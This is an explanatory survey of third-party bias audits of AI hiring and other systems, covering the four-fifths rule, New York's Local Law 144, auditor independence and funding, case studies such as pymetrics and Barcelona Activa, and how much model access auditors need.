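# Third-party bias auditing of AI systems

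## What an outside bias audit is and what it measures

A bias audit tests whether an AI system treats groups of people differently, such as whether a hiring tool advances fewer women than men or a speech recogniser makes more mistakes with one group's speech than with another's. In a third-party audit, the tester is an organisation that neither built the system nor uses it on people. Government economists developed the first audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing, as Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024) recount in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, and social scientists later adopted the method for field experiments. Researchers now regularly audit AI systems too. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, found 341 academic papers on AI audits from 2018 to 2022, most of them about particular products, models or algorithms.

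An AI product that affects people usually involves a vendor, which sells it, and a deployer, such as an employer or a police force, which uses it. Either can test the product itself, and a company's own staff have the advantage of access to the model and the records. But the company then also chooses what to test, and Birhane and colleagues note that companies rarely publish their internal audit teams' work on specific products. An outside audit is meant to solve these problems, though how well it does so depends a good deal on who asked for it.

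### Commissioned and uninvited audits

In a commissioned audit, the developer, vendor or deployer pays the auditor. In an uninvited audit, researchers, journalists or campaigners test the product without the company's request or cooperation. A commissioned auditor can negotiate access to records and models, but works for a client with a stake in the result. Uninvited auditors choose their own targets and have no obligations to the company. But Birhane and colleagues say that uninvited auditors struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation, and that companies may retaliate or attack their methods after the results are published.

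Authors disagree on whether a commissioned audit counts as "third-party". Hartmann and colleagues say it does not. They call an audit first-party when the developer does it, second-party when the developer hires a contractor, and third-party only when the auditor has no contractual relationship with the developer. They therefore classify a "big four" consultancy auditing a client's product as a second party, and see a risk of "audit washing", in which the auditor caters to the client's interests. Birhane and colleagues make the same distinction but call auditors with a contract "internal" and those without one "external", so a consultancy with no other tie to its client is still an internal auditor.

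Official usage of "third-party" is looser. When the US Department of Justice settled with Facebook over bias in its advertising system, the management consultancy Guidehouse served as an "independent third-party reviewer". This broad sense of the term covers anyone who neither built nor deployed the system, and it does little harm as long as the reader also learns who paid for the review.

### Who does the work

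The specialist firms are small and recent. Birhane and colleagues studied three, ORCAA, Eticas and BABL AI, whose clients have included Airbnb, the city of Amsterdam and the video-interview company HireVue. Large consultancies such as Deloitte and Accenture also sell audits. Some law firms pair lawyers with statisticians and data scientists. One of these, Luminos.Law, built a bias calculator for New York's hiring law and markets much of its work as "privileged and confidential", which appeals to clients who fear a lawsuit but does not help anyone else. Foxglove, a non-profit law firm in Britain, works instead for the people the systems affect.

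Industrial psychologists were evaluating hiring tests long before other groups began auditing AI systems for bias. They set the professional standards for checking whether an employment test predicts job performance, which comparing selection rates does not measure.

Academics, journalists and civil-society groups do most of the uninvited audits. The best-known example is the academic study *Gender Shades*, which tested commercial software that classifies faces. Birhane and colleagues credit it with improving products on the market and establishing algorithm audits as a field. Public laboratories don't fit neatly into either the uninvited group or the group hired by developers. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition software that developers submit voluntarily, but the developers are not paying clients.

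Audit firms publish little about their methods, so it is harder to establish what their clients receive. From public materials, Birhane and colleagues could identify assessment frameworks, document reviews and data governance plans. Audits of hiring tools are more standardized because New York's law sets a minimum: tables of applicant numbers, selection rates and ratios for each group, an account of where the data came from, and a summary that the client can post on its website.

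### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Suppose a tool screens 100 men and 100 women for interviews and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, is 50% for men and 40% for women. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so for women it is 40%/50%, or 0.8.

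That ratio is exactly at a well-known threshold. Under the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies issued in 1978, federal enforcers generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations (EEOC, 2024) cover ratios below and above four-fifths, but not a ratio of exactly four-fifths. If the tool had advanced one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78, which is below the threshold.

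The same gap in selection rates can produce very different ratios. The gap in the example is ten percentage points. With the same gap, rates of 95% and 85% give a ratio of 0.89, while rates of 15% and 5% give a ratio of 0.33. A highly selective employer can therefore fail over a difference that would draw no attention at an employer who takes nearly everyone.

The four-fifths rule also ignores sample size. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) describes two hypothetical firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women, for a ratio of 0.67. One firm had 100 applicants of each sex and the other had ten. If the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have shown adverse impact against men. Courts therefore look to tests of statistical significance, which estimate how often chance alone would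 produce a gap at least as large. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women are hired, a standard test gives a probability of about 16%, well above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. With 1,000 of each and the same rates, the ratio is still 0.8, but the probability is far below 0.1%. Under the Guidelines, a difference too small to violate the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger difference may not count if the numbers are small.

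Raghavan and Kim stress that the four-fifths threshold has never been the legal definition of discrimination, though auditors and developers often treat it as one. A ratio below the threshold is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact, and in a lawsuit the statistics are only the first step. The employer can respond that the selection method is job-related and necessary for the business, and the plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need. An audit that reports only impact ratios is relevant only to the first step.

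The rule of thumb is also losing federal support. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. In its agenda, the EEOC projected a final rule for November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines, but it had not issued one when the National Law Review described the plan. Auditors can still calculate the impact ratio without the Guidelines, and New York City has written the ratio into its own rules.

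### Equal error rates and counterfactual consistency

A comparison of selection rates does not account for who was suited to the job. The standard of equal error rates accounts for this by requiring that the tool wrongly reject the same share of suitable people in each group and wrongly advance the same share of unsuitable people.

Suppose that 50 of the 100 men and 30 of the 100 women are qualified, and that a tool advances 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people, regardless of sex. It advances 50 men (40 qualified and 10 unqualified) and 38 women (24 qualified and 14 unqualified). The error rates are the same for men and women, but the impact ratio is 0.76, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

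A tool can also have a perfect impact ratio while rejecting qualified women more often than qualified men. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, 50 in each group are qualified, and the tool advances 50 men and 50 women, for a ratio of 1.0. If 45 of those men but only 30 of those women are qualified, the tool has rejected 10% of the qualified men and 40% of the qualified women, and has advanced 20 women who cannot do the job. A developer who tunes a product to the impact ratio alone could produce this result, and Raghavan and Kim warn that such tests become easier to game once developers use them as a target.

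Better engineering cannot remove the conflict. Write q for the qualified share of a group, t for the share of qualified people whom the tool advances, and f for the share of unqualified people whom it advances. The group's selection rate is then

q × t + (1 − q) × f.

If t and f are the same for two groups, their selection rates differ by the difference in q multiplied by (t − f). The selection rates are therefore equal only if the groups are equally qualified or if t equals f, which means the tool does not distinguish qualified from unqualified people. Where qualification rates differ, or where the records used to measure qualification are skewed, a useful tool cannot have both equal selection rates and equal t and f across groups, so somebody has to decide which standard matters.

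Counterfactual consistency requires an individual's output to stay the same when the auditor changes only a sign of group membership. A typical test sends the same CV through the tool under a man's name and then under a woman's. A tool that ignores names but marks down gaps in employment would pass. If more of the women have taken time out to raise children, though, it may still advance 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.6. A tool that deducts points for women's names would fail the test, but if the women in the pool have stronger CVs, it might still advance 50 of each group, for a ratio of 1.0, although 60 of the women would have advanced under men's names.

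These measures also need different evidence, and the available evidence often determines which one an auditor reports. Selection rates need only outcomes and group labels. A counterfactual test needs permission, or at least a way, to send inputs to the system and see the outputs. Error rates need the right answer for each case, and an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done. In face and speech recognition, the tester knows who is in the photograph or what the speaker said, so error rates are the usual measure.

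### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, makes a yearly bias audit a condition of using an automated hiring or promotion tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective". The duty falls on the employer or employment agency, not the vendor. The law applies only where the tool's output is the only factor in the decision, outweighs every other criterion, or overrides conclusions people reached by other means. It therefore does not cover an employer who gives the software's score the same weight as an interviewer's.

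DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the required statistics. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor does the same with the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The scoring rate is a weak substitute for the selection rate when the employer wants only the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0, even if only the 20 highest scorers get interviews and 16 of them are men.

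The auditor makes these calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. The rule takes its categories from the EEO-1, a form on which large employers report the make-up of their workforce to the federal government. In practice, there are two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and fourteen combinations. The categories do not include age or disability. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026 to end the reporting requirement, so the city's definition depends on a form that is being discontinued.

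Auditors must state how many people they left out because their sex or race was unknown. They may omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must justify the omission and still give that group's numbers. In the city's own worked example of some 2,570 applicants, only one of the fourteen combined groups, Native American or Alaska Native women, has an impact ratio below 0.8 (0.789). An auditor could omit that ratio because the group has 17 applicants, under 1% of the total. If one more of the 17 had been successful, the ratio would have been 0.90.

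The rule excludes anyone who has helped use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who is employed by, or has a material financial interest in, the employer or the vendor. The first draft would have accepted auditors from inside the company if they had not worked on the tool. A witness at a public hearing urged DCWP to go back to that version, arguing that insiders know the systems best and that the outside audit industry was still young, but the city declined. The definition does not mention the auditor's fee, however, and DCWP's list of frequently asked questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that a vendor may arrange the audit of its own product. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. An "independent auditor" under Local Law 144 can therefore be what Hartmann and colleagues call a second party.

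Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the results on the employment section of its website and keep it there for at least six months after last using the tool. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of people in unknown categories, and the applicant numbers, rates and impact ratios for every group.

The rule sets no pass mark. Its requirements do not include the four-fifths line, and DCWP tells employers that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the agency passes complaints of discrimination to the city's Commission on Human Rights. Another of the rule's worked examples concerns a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The tool's impact ratio is 0.82 for women, just above the four-fifths line, but 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian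 women. An employer who published that table would have met the audit requirement and could keep using the tool for the rest of the year.

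## Commissioning an audit: who pays, what is tested and who may publish

New York's rule specifies the statistics and bars auditors who have a stake in the tool or the client, but it leaves most other terms to the contracting parties. Before testing starts, someone must choose the auditor, agree a fee, and decide what the auditor will examine, which standard to apply and who may see the results. A client can use any of these terms to make a good result more likely without interfering in the tests.

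### How auditors and clients interpreted New York's law

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners working under the law. The interviews took place between July and December 2023, the first months of enforcement. The sample is small. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published audits declined. Most of the auditors liked the law's aim but did not think the law worked well, although they made money from it.

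The interviewees did four jobs, and some did more than one. Some prepared clients for an audit by helping them collect and organise data, some carried out the audit and wrote the report, some advised clients on reducing disparities, and some certified that somebody else had done an audit properly. They disagreed about whether one firm could combine these jobs. One interviewee saw no conflict between auditing a client and advising it. Two others gave advice but thought an auditor never should, so they refused to call themselves auditors. Both said this wider consulting paid better than helping with audits.

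Independence was just as open to interpretation. Many interviewees audited companies they already had a relationship with. Some employers had done early audits in-house, reasoning that a different department counted as independent. But the final rule excludes anyone who works for the employer.

Employers also decided for themselves whether the law applied to them, since that depends on how much weight they give the tool's score. Two employers could buy the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Interviewees who knew how the law was drafted said that vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition of a covered tool.

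Vendors also had leverage because they often held the records. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party", and two others said they could not get necessary data because of non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers. The city's guidance on choosing the data was so sparse that, according to one auditor, a dishonest colleague could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another interviewee described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the split in the US population. Two employers' published ratios can therefore differ because their records were assembled differently, even if their tools treat applicants identically.

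### Who pays, and what else the auditor sells

The client usually chooses and pays the auditor. This arrangement is simple, puts the cost on the company that profits from the product, and gives the client some reason to cooperate. But the auditor wants to be hired again, which gives it a reason to please the client.

There is little direct evidence on how bias audits are affected when companies choose and pay their own auditors, but there is a good deal from other fields. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on auditing in several areas, including finance, the environment and supply chains. Car owners who can choose where to have their emissions tested tend to avoid stations that fail their cars. Researchers have found similar pressure towards leniency in credit ratings, accounting and supply-chain audits.

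Selling the client other services adds to the pressure on the auditor. The argument for allowing it is that an auditor who has just found a problem knows the system well enough to help fix it. Fisher Phillips, a US employment law firm, advises employers to look for auditors who will stay on after the report. One auditor interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that clients needed help with their data before a decent audit was possible. But the auditor may end up judging its own advice, or soften a finding to protect a larger contract.

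Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, is the standard warning about auditors who sell other services to the companies they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from the company for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 then banned auditors of public companies from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. New York's hiring law has no equivalent ban. The research that Raji and colleagues review mostly supports such a ban. Financial auditors did worse work when their clients seemed willing to buy other services later, and emissions-testing stations with more to sell passed more cars that should have failed. One study found no such effect on the independent reports that accounting firms write for takeover targets.

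### The pymetrics contract

A 2020 audit of pymetrics shows what a more careful contract can achieve. The company sold employers a screening tool based on twelve short games. A client's best employees in a given job played the games, and a model then identified applicants who played similarly. The company said it tested every model and deployed only those that satisfied the four-fifths rule. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Northeastern University checked that claim with the company's cooperation.

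The university team auditing pymetrics considered working unpaid to avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. They decided against it because it would set a precedent that only people who can afford to work unpaid count as objective, and because graduate students would be doing some of the work. Instead, pymetrics paid the university a grant of $104,465, all of it before the team delivered any findings. The company therefore could not make payment depend on a good result, though the hope of future work could still influence an auditor.

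The contract kept the company's source code, data and internal manuals confidential but let the team publish everything else, including unfavourable results. If the team found a problem, pymetrics had 30 days to fix it before the team could discuss it publicly, a practice borrowed from computer security. The company could review drafts, but the auditors had the final say. The lead auditor promised in a *Non-Competition Agreement* not to work for a competitor for six months afterwards. The contract, the budget and a lightly redacted copy of the final report are on *Algorithm Audits*, a web page about the team's work with willing companies.

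The audit team wrote that final report alone. The academic paper has eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. According to a footnote, the company's staff contributed to the background, design and discussion of the paper but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

Pymetrics had more influence over the scope. The auditors agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule as the standard, the impact ratio as the measure, or the categories of race and sex. They also agreed not to examine combined groups such as Black women, an analysis New York's law would later require. They did not assess whether the games measured anything relevant to the job, or review the company's yearly checks on real applicants. Within those limits, they chose their own tests and did not tell the company in advance what they were.

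The auditors found that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and that the models did not take race or sex as inputs. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the checks by manipulating the data a client would supply. Nothing in the software stopped a pymetrics data scientist from skipping the checks and uploading a model. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

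These results are good evidence that the standard product's pre-release test worked as advertised in the summer of 2020. They are much weaker evidence of how applicants fared at particular employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) argues that this has to be checked separately for each position.

Raji and colleagues think pymetrics compromised the audit's independence by helping to frame the questions. That is a fair criticism of the scope, but Wilson and colleagues listed what they had left out, so readers can take those omissions into account. HireVue, the video-interview company, was less open about its audit by ORCAA. Raji and colleagues report that ORCAA reviewed the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue then made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results.

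### Confidentiality and legal privilege

If the contract gives the client ownership of the report, the client can publish it, withhold it or quote only the favorable parts. Confidentiality protects vendors' trade secrets and applicants' privacy, and a company may look harder for problems if it doesn't have to announce each one. But when a report is kept confidential, applicants, regulators and the vendor's other customers learn nothing from the audit.

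Some clients hire the auditor through a lawyer. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and it can extend to an expert whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. If the privilege applies, an opponent in a lawsuit generally cannot demand the auditor's report, so an employer can check its tool for problems and fix them without creating a report that plaintiffs could use against it.

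Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so a plaintiff can still seek the employer's applicant records and have another statistician calculate the same ratios. An employer that cites an audit in court as proof of its good conduct may have to hand over the rest of it. Privilege also cannot cover the summary that New York requires employers to post. But an employer could commission a privileged audit first, change the tool or the data until the numbers improved, and only then pay for the public one. Readers of the posted summary could not tell that this had happened. That may be a good outcome if the employer fixed the tool, but not if it only found a more favourable set of records.

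Raji and colleagues suggest a compromise in which auditors register every report and release at least a summary, either to the public or to vetted readers. This would make it harder to hide a bad result, but it would also give companies a reason to commission fewer voluntary audits.

### Proposed safeguards

Several proposals would make auditors less dependent on their clients. Brundage and colleagues discuss many of them as applied to safety and security audits of leading AI developers, where the client usually has even more power because it also controls access to the system.

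The mildest remedy is disclosure, for example through a public register of auditors' financial ties. It is cheap and lets readers discount a report, but the conflict of interest remains. A stricter remedy would limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client. In other professions, concern often begins at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An audit firm with only five clients must get at least 20% from one of them, so a strict limit would favour large consultancies over the small specialists that do much of this work.

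Cooling-off periods make people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits, which reduces the temptation to go easy on a future employer or an old colleague. The objection is that few people have the necessary expertise, and many of them have worked for the companies being audited. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors while someone else leads the audit.

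Mandatory rotation, which forces a client to change auditors every few years, addresses a similar problem. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which inspectors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. But an auditor also learns how a client's systems work, and a replacement has to start again. Studies of rotation in financial auditing have had mixed results.

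A more radical proposal is to have someone other than the client, such as a regulator, an insurer or an industry-wide fund, appoint and pay the auditor. The best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat. Environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central pool paid them than when the factories they inspected did. The trial also assigned auditors to factories at random and re-checked some of their readings, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment.

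Raji and colleagues favour this approach. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to client payment, but they decline to recommend one because there is so little evidence on which works best. Each option has a weakness. Regulators often lack the staff, an industry fund could end up under the industry's control, and an insurer cares mainly about discrimination that leads to a claim. Rejected applicants are unlikely to bring a claim if they never learn that a tool was involved.

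Accreditation would address auditors' competence as well as their independence. Auditing a hiring tool in New York currently requires no licence or qualification. In supply-chain auditing, better-trained teams found more violations. In finance, inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US body that oversees auditors of public companies, improved quality partly because weaker firms left the market. But research on state licences for accountants, dentists and teachers has found little consistent effect on quality, and licensing tends to reduce the supply of practitioners. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body to a government licence. They also note that very detailed standards can encourage box-ticking.

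In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied the audit provisions in European and British laws on online platforms. They warn that traditional audit firms could impose their own standardised methods on the field, and that more ambitious techniques from research might not be used when work is subcontracted and deadlines are tight.

The lack of agreed qualifications for auditors extends beyond New York. In September 2026 the White House released an accord under which major AI companies are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the complaint closely matches what the New York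 auditors described three years earlier.

### The model, the product or the whole process

The contract must also define the boundaries of the system under test. The narrowest audit covers only the model, the software that turns an application into a score. A product audit, such as the pymetrics audit, also covers the vendor's settings, cut-off scores and internal checks. An audit of the whole hiring process adds what people do before and after the software runs, such as writing the job description, choosing search terms and deciding whom to interview.

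The argument for a narrow scope is that it gives clear answers. Raji and colleagues point out that auditors with vague instructions produce results that are hard to act on, and recommend replacing a question like "Is there bias?" with one about a specific legal duty, such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular part of US housing law. The argument against a narrow scope is that job applicants, for example, experience the whole hiring process, and the software may be a small part of it. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, cites New York's hiring law as one that appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

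An audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, shows what a wider scope can add. The agency matches registered jobseekers with employers' vacancies. An analyst turns the employer's requirements into search terms, runs them through the commercial recruitment platform TalentClue, reviews the resulting profiles and sends the employer a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, studied about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022. Galdón-Clavell works for the audit firm Eticas but did this audit as part of an EU research project. Even here, the funding conditions restricted the audit to bias and fairness.

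Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the remainder were all men, these shares imply an impact ratio of about 0.93 for women, which would not worry most auditors. The shortlisting stage looked different once Galdón-Clavell separated the jobs by type:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate divided by men's |
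|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Paying €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Paying over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |

Women did as well as men in part-time and low-paid work but worse in full-time and better-paid work. An overall figure can hide this, because good results in one kind of job offset bad results in another. Employers' choices from a shortlist can also offset the analysts' choices in drawing it up.

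Galdón-Clavell overstates the case in arguing that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found that the agency did not discriminate. New York's rule has no pass mark, and as Groves and colleagues explain, "selection" under the law includes advancing to the next stage as well as being hired. In 2017 the agency shortlisted roughly 18% of candidates, with a gap of about 6.5 percentage points between men and women, which implies a ratio of around 0.7. An auditor who calculated shortlisting rates that year would have seen the disparity without breaking the figures down by job. By 2022 the overall rate had fallen to about 9% and the gap to under 1.3 points, for a ratio of at least about 0.86. An auditor that year would have had little reason to look further. The result therefore depends on the year and the hiring stage examined, as well as on the breadth of the audit.

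The wide scope also made it impossible to say what had caused the gaps. The records contained nothing about candidates' qualifications or experience, and 24% did not give the candidate's gender. TalentClue's matching method was secret from both the agency and the auditor. The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did, what search terms they used or the reasons for shortlisting decisions. The agency did not systematically collect outcomes from employers, so even the reassuring figure for hiring may be based on incomplete records.

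Galdón-Clavell compared the records with Barcelona's labour force survey and found that they contained essentially no adults aged 55 and over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. This could mean that the agency failed to reach them, that searches excluded them, or that somebody removed them when preparing the data. Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

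Clients do better to settle these questions before buying the product. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make documentation, evaluation results and operational data a condition of purchase, since a vendor has much less reason to provide them once it has the contract.

### When the objective is at fault

An audit can cover every stage of a process without examining the goal of that process. In 2019 researchers published a study of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted each patient's future cost as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*).

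Cost is a poor stand-in for medical need if some patients get less care than others for the same illness. Suppose a health system spends $8,000 a year on a white patient and $6,000 on a Black patient who is equally ill. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly will rank the Black patient lower. The researchers found the same pattern in the real system, where Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. A measure closer to medical need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

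An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs for each group could have found nothing wrong, because the algorithm was good at predicting costs, the task its developers had set. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore want auditors to report who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered, and why the quantity the system predicts is a fair substitute for the real goal.

A paying client can keep some questions out of the contract, and the auditor may not be qualified to answer them anyway. Both problems arose in the audit of pymetrics' hiring games. The company and the auditors agreed that the audit would not examine the company's choice of fairness standard. The auditors, who were computer scientists, also said they lacked the expertise to judge whether the games measured abilities that matter for the job. An industrial psychologist could have tested that, but only if the contract had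 called for one.

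## Choosing model access, test data and computing resources

The auditor in Barcelona had five years of records but never saw how the recruitment platform matched candidates, so the audit could measure gaps between men and women but not explain them. An auditor with a copy of the software but no records could have examined the matching process but not measured those gaps. Before testing starts, the auditor and the client must agree on how much of the system the auditor will see, whose data will go through it, and how many tests the budget allows.

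### Levels of access

Logs from real use record who applied and what the tool decided, which is enough to calculate selection rates, but they contain nothing about people who never applied. With black-box access, the auditor chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, so they can test cases that have not yet come up. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the score behind a yes-or-no decision. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and the intermediate values it calculates for each input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "outside-the-box" access for the surrounding material, such as code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

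| What the auditor sees | Bias questions it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from real use | Which groups did the tool favour in practice? | How would it treat other people? |
| Outputs for chosen inputs | Does changing a name change the result? Does the tool make more errors with one group? | Why does it do so, and do real users resemble the test cases? |
| Scores | Does one group fall just short of the cut-off or far below it? | How does the model arrive at the score? |
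| Internal layers and weights | Does the model pick up group membership from other information? | What happens to real applicants? |
| Training data, code and documents | Did the developer leave a group out, or choose a skewed objective? | How does the finished model behave? |

Asking for a system's scores as well as its decisions is a modest request, and the scores can change how an auditor interprets a result. If every man scores 71 and every woman 69, a cut-off of 70 rejects all the women and none of the men. A 50-point gap could produce the same decisions, so an auditor who sees only the decisions cannot distinguish the two cases. Lowering the cut-off slightly would fix the first case but not the second.

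Training data and documents are more useful for identifying possible bias than for confirming it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that developers can build many models from the same data, and that these models may differ in fairness. Documents can still help an auditor decide what to test. If a hiring product sorts applicants into job categories before scoring them, an auditor who sees only the final scores may not realise this, but one who has read about the sorting can test it separately. Documents also show what a system was designed to optimise. Around 2017, one of the objectives in Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional posts. Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify that choice.

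### Why companies resist deeper access

Companies fear that giving auditors access could reveal trade secrets, expose personal data and help attackers. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that even people with ordinary query access have extracted training data and worked out characteristics of a model from its outputs.

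These are reasonable concerns, but a company also has an interest in limiting what an auditor can find. In *OATH*, Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024) observe that a company can dismiss bias found from outputs alone as an "overlooked bug", because the auditor cannot trace the cause. Casper and colleagues report that Google told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim they call unsubstantiated.

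Casper and colleagues propose several ways to give auditors deep access while limiting leaks. The company can keep the model on its own servers and let auditors run analyses through a remote interface. It can give them a mock model and mock data to develop their tests, then run those tests on the real ones. Or it can bring them on site under confidentiality agreements, much as nuclear inspectors visit plants. All of these options carry some risk. Someone who sends enough detailed queries through the interface may be able to reconstruct the model, and on-site work is expensive. But the company already accepts some risk of leaks by trusting its own staff with the same secrets, even though competitors regularly try to recruit them.

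An auditor who works on the company's machines also depends on the company for computing time. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that those that designed their own tests but relied on others for computing power, data or model access had at most partial independence. Few of these projects resemble a commissioned bias audit, but the same problem arises when a vendor can withdraw an auditor's account or limit the auditor's queries during the audit.

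### How much access a fairness estimate needs

Goyal and colleagues tested how much an audit gains from more model access, data and computing power. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. Each classifier made a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers, one of which encoded the person's group. To produce a wide range of disparities, the researchers penalised the gap between the groups when training some classifiers and rewarded it when training others.

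They then trained a separate neural network to act as the auditor. It estimated the gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions from 4, 10, 50 or 100 queries, half from each group, and a classifier's answers to them. They trained it on 1,155 classifiers and tested it on 253 others, comparing its estimates with gaps measured on 10,000 separate inputs.

The researchers varied access in five steps, from the bare prediction to the raw score and then through three internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output. "Computing power" here means the size of the estimator, from 500 to 200,000 adjustable numbers. They ran each combination 64 times and compared the best runs:

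| What the auditor gets more of | Fall in the average error |
|---|---|
| Computing power | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Queries, with an estimator of at least 10,000 adjustable numbers | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Model access | 0.01 to 0.03 |

An error of 0.10 is ten percentage points. If a tool advances 50% of men and 40% of women, the impact ratio is 0.8. An auditor whose estimate of the gap is off by ten points could put the women's rate at 50% or 30%, for a ratio of 1.0 or 0.6. An error of three points would give 0.86 or 0.74. With 4 or 10 queries, deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.02. With 100 queries and a large estimator, the predictions alone gave quite accurate results.

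Access to the model's internals matters little here because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The main difficulty is getting enough outputs. With two queries per group, the observed selection rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If an auditor compares the two groups' rates directly and both are near 50%, the standard error of the difference, a measure of the typical chance error, is about ten percentage points with 100 queries split evenly between the groups. With 10,000 queries, it falls to about one point. Examining the model's internals on the same 100 cases adds little information about other people.

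The result for computing power needs more caution because it applies to auditors who train an estimator. An auditor who counts outcomes can do the arithmetic on a laptop. Some of the smallest estimators also had internal layers only one or two units wide, so part of the gain came from replacing an estimator that was barely usable. In most bias audits, running the product on enough cases is likely to take the most computing power.

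### Detecting falsified answers

Access made much more difference in a second experiment, in which the company might lie. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small classifiers and falsified half of the answers the auditor received, replacing each with the classifier's answer to a similar input that had the opposite result. They measured how often a detector ranked a falsified answer as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.50 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

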